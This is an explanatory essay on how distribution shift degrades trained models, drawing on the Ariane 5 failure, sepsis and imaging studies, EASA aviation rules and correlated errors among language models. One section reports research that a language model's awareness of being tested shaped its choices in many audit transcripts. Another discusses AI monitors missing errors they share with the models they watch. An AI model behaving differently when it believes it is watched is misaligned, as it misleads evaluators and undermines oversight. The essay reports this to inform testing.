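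A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers write a learning procedure, which adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. To test the model, developers usually hold back some of the examples from training and count how many it gets right. That score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on similar cases, but a much less reliable one for cases of a different kind.

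### What distribution shift does to a test score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data the model meets in use. Suppose that a model is right on 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the test cases are unfamiliar, its accuracy in the test is

0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 97.6%.

The model then goes into use somewhere else, where 30% of cases are unfamiliar. Its accuracy there is

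0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%.

Nobody has changed the model, but it now makes more than five times as many errors, and about 90% of them are on unfamiliar cases.

The original test would have given little warning of this. Out of 1,000 test cases, only about 10 would have been unfamiliar. If the model got 6 of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on unfamiliar cases would run from 26% to 88%. Its overall accuracy in the new place could then be from about 76% to 95%. Even this rough forecast assumes that the developers knew which 10 cases were unfamiliar and how common such cases would become.

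Every normal Ariane 5 flight would have taken the horizontal bias value (BH) outside the familiar range, so a test that simulated a normal flight would probably have revealed the fault. A trained model in a new setting may still get most cases right, and it may stay in use for a long time before anyone notices the extra errors.

The right answer can also change while the inputs look the same. The azimuth of 90 degrees on Flight VA241 suited most missions but was wrong for that one. Similarly, if a hospital changes its rules for diagnosing a disease, a model trained under the old rules may give the wrong answer for a patient whose record resembles those in its training data.

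### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

De Florio calls the Flight 501 failure an "assumption-versus-context clash". The assumption was that BH would fit into 16 bits, and the context was Ariane 5's faster climb. For a trained model, the corresponding assumption is that new cases will resemble its training examples. De Florio was writing about software in general, so extending the idea to trained models is an inference, though it fits them well.

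In both cases, the reused part does not show where its test results stop applying. The SRI's code contained no explanation of why the conversion of BH had no guard. A model's weights don't include a list of the hospitals, cameras or users that its training data covered. Anyone reusing either one has to get that information elsewhere.

The two cases are less alike in their limits. The SRI's conversion worked for every BH value up to 32,767, including values well above any reached on Ariane 4, and failed above that. A model that reads X-rays has no such single limit. It may work well with a new type of scanner and badly after a small change in how staff position the patient, and usually the only way to find out is to test it.

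The SRI's computer also raised an exception. Many models that sort inputs into categories have no equivalent, because they have to choose one of the categories they know. Suppose that a model trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a lorry, and its internal scores come out as 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The usual formula turns these scores into a probability of

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 98% for "dog".

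The 98% depends only on the gap between the two scores. It does not measure how closely the picture resembles anything in the training data.

This contrast is only partial, because the OBC steered using the diagnostic pattern that followed the exception as if it were flight data. In its effect on the OBC, the failure was much like a model's confident wrong answer.

Comparing the two is arguably misleading. It could lead people to look for a hidden numerical limit like 32,767 in every model, or to assume that a model must fail as soon as conditions are unfamiliar. Developers want models to handle new cases, and models often do. Also, the SRI's engineers had found the unprotected conversion and judged it safe, whereas gaps in training data often go unnoticed.

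These objections are right about how models fail. They do not affect the main practical lesson of Flight 501, that somebody has to compare the new conditions with the ones already tested.

### What models lose in a new hospital

Medicine provides some of the clearest measurements, because researchers can test the same model on patients from several hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used records of 216,536 intensive-care stays from one Swiss collection (HiRID) and two American ones (MIMIC-IV and eICU).

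They trained three types of neural network on one collection and used them unchanged on another. For comparison, they trained the same types on the new location's data. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the average results across the three types.

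| Trained on | Used on | AUROC of the imported model | AUROC of a locally trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (US) | HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.659 | 0.745 | 0.086 |
| eICU (US) | HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.666 | 0.745 | 0.079 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | MIMIC-IV (US) | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.102 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | eICU (US) | 0.607 | 0.702 | 0.095 |

The imported model did worse in all 12 comparisons, by about 0.09 on average, which is more than a third of the local models' advantage over guessing. Both models were tested on the same patients, so the gap can't be due to one hospital having patients who are harder to predict.

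The shift in the study was probably fairly large, since every transfer was between Switzerland and the United States. Of 48 measurements that change during a stay, such as blood pressure, 16 to 18 differed by a medium or large amount between the Swiss collection and each American one. Only 7 differed that much between the two American collections, so a model moved between those two might lose less performance.

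A well-known earlier case, from 2021, is a sepsis model sold by the medical-records company Epic. Outside researchers tested it in American hospitals and found an AUROC of only 0.63, which Tranchellini and colleagues describe as far lower than the developer's own figure.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports a similar loss of performance in cancer diagnosis. Researchers took models that predict whether a breast mass is malignant and tested them on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells imaging software. All of them, including one designed so that people could follow its reasoning, did worse than on the original data, and AUROC fell by an average of 0.12.

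Moving a model to a new site does not always do this much harm. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* (2026) describes a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its developers trained it on scans from several institutions, then tested it on mostly younger trauma patients from a hospital in Iraq, where it achieved an AUROC of 0.960. It also did well on a second external dataset, in which most scans had slices 0.625 mm thick, compared with 3 to 5 mm in the training data.

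But a high AUROC shows only that a model ranks cases well. To use the model, a hospital must also choose a threshold, the score above which it reports a bleed. At the default threshold, this model's sensitivity on the Iraqi scans was 0.774, so it missed about 23% of the positive cases. A hospital could not have learned this from the AUROC of 0.960 alone. The move to Iraq may not be the reason for the misses, because adjusting the threshold had improved the results on the original data too.

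A model that performs well at one outside hospital may perform worse at another. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026), neural networks that detected kidney injury scored 0.956 to 0.963 on the American MIMIC-IV data, but at another outside site one scored 0.912 and another only 0.818. The ranking of the models also changed with the task. At that second site, a network called LSTM-attention scored higher than one called Masked CNN at detecting current injury (0.864 versus 0.818), but lower at predicting injury 72 hours ahead (0.631 versus 0.759).

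Many developers never run such a test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data, and that none had tested for robustness to noise or a change of setting. Published outside results may also overstate how well models usually perform, since researchers with stronger models have more reason to seek an outside test. Like the Ariane 5 partners, a hospital choosing a model from published scores often has a good record from elsewhere and no evidence from its own conditions.

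### When a model can recognise a test

Given the same inputs, the SRI behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and this may change what they do, so a test can differ from real use even when the conditions are otherwise the same.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the published report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a language model from the company Anthropic. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge model then scored each transcript of an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by the model. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%.

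This is a serious problem if the model rarely has the same suspicion in ordinary use, because the tests may then misrepresent how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real. The tests may still be representative if it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, and the 43% figure alone doesn't show which is the case.

The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If awareness makes a model more careful, a good test result overstates how safely it will behave in use. If it makes the model go along with an obviously artificial scenario, a bad result may overstate the danger. A simulated Ariane 5 flight would not have had this problem, because the SRI could only respond to the numbers it received.

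### Declaring where a model may be used

The inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare the restrictions on their equipment, and aviation regulators are developing a version of this idea for trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, not the space agency ESA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, but they are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that the agency had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

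EASA's approach centres on a declaration called an operational design domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that it must give the ranges and distributions of the operating parameters the model is designed for. They quote an EASA objective under which the applicant should trace these parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system. Nobody did this for the SRI, where it would have meant tracing BH to the rocket's trajectory.

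The distribution of the data matters because a wide range can include conditions with very few examples. A developer might have 10,000 pictures of runways and declare a visibility range of 500 metres to 10 km. If only five of those pictures show visibility below 1 km, the developer has almost no evidence about landings in fog.

Declaring limits is much harder for a model than it would have been for BH. Suppose that a landing system uses a camera, and its developers describe conditions with six parameters, such as light, visibility and runway width. If they divide each parameter into 5 ranges, there are

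5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

A collection of 100,000 pictures would average about six per combination, and many rare combinations would have none. The developers must also have chosen the right parameters. If the camera system fails when low sun reflects off a wet runway, a declaration that lists light and rain separately may not reveal that failure.

Declaring that "BH must not exceed 32,767" would have identified where the SRI would fail, whereas the limits of a trained model's operational design domain usually mark where its developers have evidence that it works. The model may fail inside those limits or work well outside them.

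Werner and colleagues write that EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools for meeting them. They also say that existing aviation standards, including DO-178, are insufficient for AI-based systems because their developers work from data instead of detailed requirements. New industry standards for AI, ED-324 and ARP6983, were due in 2026.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its guidance to systems operating with a person only remotely present, or not present at all (EASA, 2026). The declaration for these systems has to be more complete, because no pilot is there to notice when conditions go beyond it.

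In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants about the boundaries of the intended operating domain, among other things, and also ask "What should the system not be used for?" Asking the SRI's supplier that last question might have revealed the assumption about Ariane 4's trajectory.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A written limit is useful only if someone checks it. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) notes that certification guidance requires supervision of environmental conditions and checks that they match the training distribution. Some of this is simple. If the declaration requires visibility of at least 1 km, an ordinary sensor can check whether current visibility meets that limit.

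Other detectors check the input itself. For example, a detector can compare a new picture with the training pictures and raise an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The developers must set the threshold for this difference. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar cases but also raises more false alarms on familiar ones.

The model described earlier is right on 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. This example adds a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar cases and, by mistake, 5% of familiar ones. The detector's rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model is no more accurate on unflagged cases than on flagged cases of the same kind. The table shows the effect for 10,000 cases.

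| | 1% of cases unfamiliar | 30% of cases unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 585 | 3,050 |
| Share of flagged cases that are really unfamiliar | 15% | 89% |
| Accuracy without the detector | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases not flagged | 98.0% | 96.4% |

In the new setting, the detector removes most of the extra errors, but someone has to handle the 3,050 flagged cases. In the original setting, it helps little, and 85% of its alarms are false. Staff who get used to ignoring alarms there may also ignore them when conditions change.

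A detector's measured error rates have the same weakness as the model's own test score, because researchers have to choose which unfamiliar inputs to test it on. A detector that catches 90% of pictures taken in snow may catch far fewer pictures from a camera with a dirty lens. No detector that looks only at inputs can help when the inputs are familiar but the right answer has changed, as on Flight VA241.

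The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In one sense, the Operand Error on Flight 501 detected the unfamiliar input perfectly, but the SRI responded by shutting down. A hospital can pass a flagged scan to a doctor, but an aircraft that gets an alarm a few seconds before touchdown needs another way to land or enough time to climb away.

Unfamiliar data is easier to handle in science, where researchers can usually take time to examine a strange result. *Operational range bounding of spectroscopy models with anomaly detection* (2024) uses anomaly detection to identify where models can work reliably on data from missions like Ariel, a planned space telescope that will study the atmospheres of distant planets. This is meant to keep wrong extrapolations out of the mission's published data. Planets flagged as anomalies may be the most interesting to observe, and researchers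 can use them to improve the training data or build a different model for them.

De Florio proposed something similar for ordinary software, with programs that continuously compare their design assumptions with current conditions as they run. Checking BH would have taken a couple of comparisons. For a trained model, the assumption that new data resemble its training data is so broad that any detector can check only part of it.

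### Testing a model where people will use it

Testing a model on data from the place where it will be used is the closest equivalent of running the SRI on Ariane 5's trajectory. Neither test requires anyone to guess in advance what will go wrong. Suppose a hospital tests the model from the earlier example on 200 of its own past cases. If the model were as accurate as in its original test, it would make about 5 errors. At 86.6% accuracy it would make about 27, and the hospital would know there was a problem even if it didn't know the cause.

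A small trial can find a large loss like this but can easily miss a rare, dangerous failure. If the model fails on a kind of case that makes up 0.5% of patients, a trial of 200 patients will include one such case on average and has about a 37% chance of including none. Cases like these still require declared limits and targeted tests.

Averages can hide a failure too. Suppose a model is right on 97% of 900 patients at one hospital and 70% of 100 patients at another. Its combined accuracy is 94.3%, which looks acceptable but describes neither hospital well. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing medical AI, therefore calls for results from each site as well as a pooled average. It treats tests at outside sites as a primary safety requirement.

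Tranchellini and colleagues compared several ways a hospital can fix a problem with an imported model. A new model trained on only 5% of the local data did worse than the imported one in 8 of 12 comparisons, but a new model trained on 50% did better in all 12. A small hospital may therefore have to start with an imported model, even though it can expect some loss in performance.

The best way to adapt that model depends on how much local data the hospital has. Fine-tuning, the usual method, continues training an existing model on some local cases, and it consistently did worse than the alternatives. With little local data, retraining the imported model worked well, and so did training on both hospitals' data together. With a medium amount, methods that make the two hospitals' data look more alike to the model gave the steadiest gains. Because adaptation changes the model, its earlier test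 results no longer fully apply, and the hospital should hold back some local cases to test the new version.

One trial is not enough to validate a model for long-term use. Engineers knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory in advance, but a hospital's patients, equipment and procedures keep changing. *TRIAGE* warns that a model trained on historical data may "degrade silently". EASA also wants applicants to explain how they will detect data drift, a gradual change in the incoming data, after a system enters service.

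### Would a different model make a good backup?

Two copies of a model with no randomness will make the same mistake on the same input, much as the two SRIs did. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this, because language models share many of their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one comparison, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another, 349 models answered a different set of questions, usually with ten options each, and the figures were 42% and 13%.

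Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their makers and designs differed, which makes it harder to find a backup that is both good and different. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

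Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that give the right answer all count as wrong. This would affect the best models most, because they make fewer real errors. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, where errors were measured against human ratings.

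More recent results point the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. (Beating the best model is a demanding test, because the vote counts weak and strong models equally, and nobody knows which model is best without an answer key.)

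*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula turns this into a measure of how much a second or third opinion is worth. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by

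ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n.

For three forecasters with unrelated errors, the result is 0.33, so averaging removes two-thirds of the variance. For three people with a correlation of 0.2 it is about 0.47. For the three language models it is

0.77 + 0.23 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.85.

Three models therefore reduce the variance about as much as 1.2 independent ones would (1 ÷ 0.85). Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation could not bring the variance below 77% of its original value.

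Shared mistakes also affect how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced model to monitor another's actions as typical practice, and reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from watching for harmful behaviour, so these error rates do not carry over directly. But developers should measure how often a monitor misses the mistakes of the particular model it watches, instead of assuming that the two are independent because different companies made them.

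A backup of a different kind offers a better chance. Werner and colleagues describe an example from ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. It relies on precalculated data that is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the data, but they lose some of it. A hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data remains correct. Engineers can guarantee this because they can check each of the networks' outputs against the right answer in the original data.

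Most uses of trained models have no complete set of right answers, so the backup has to get its information in another way. In the camera-based landing system, a second neural network using the same pictures might also fail in low sun on a wet runway. A receiver that follows a radio beam from the airport would not be affected by the sun, but it would have its own faults and would work only at airports that transmit a beam.
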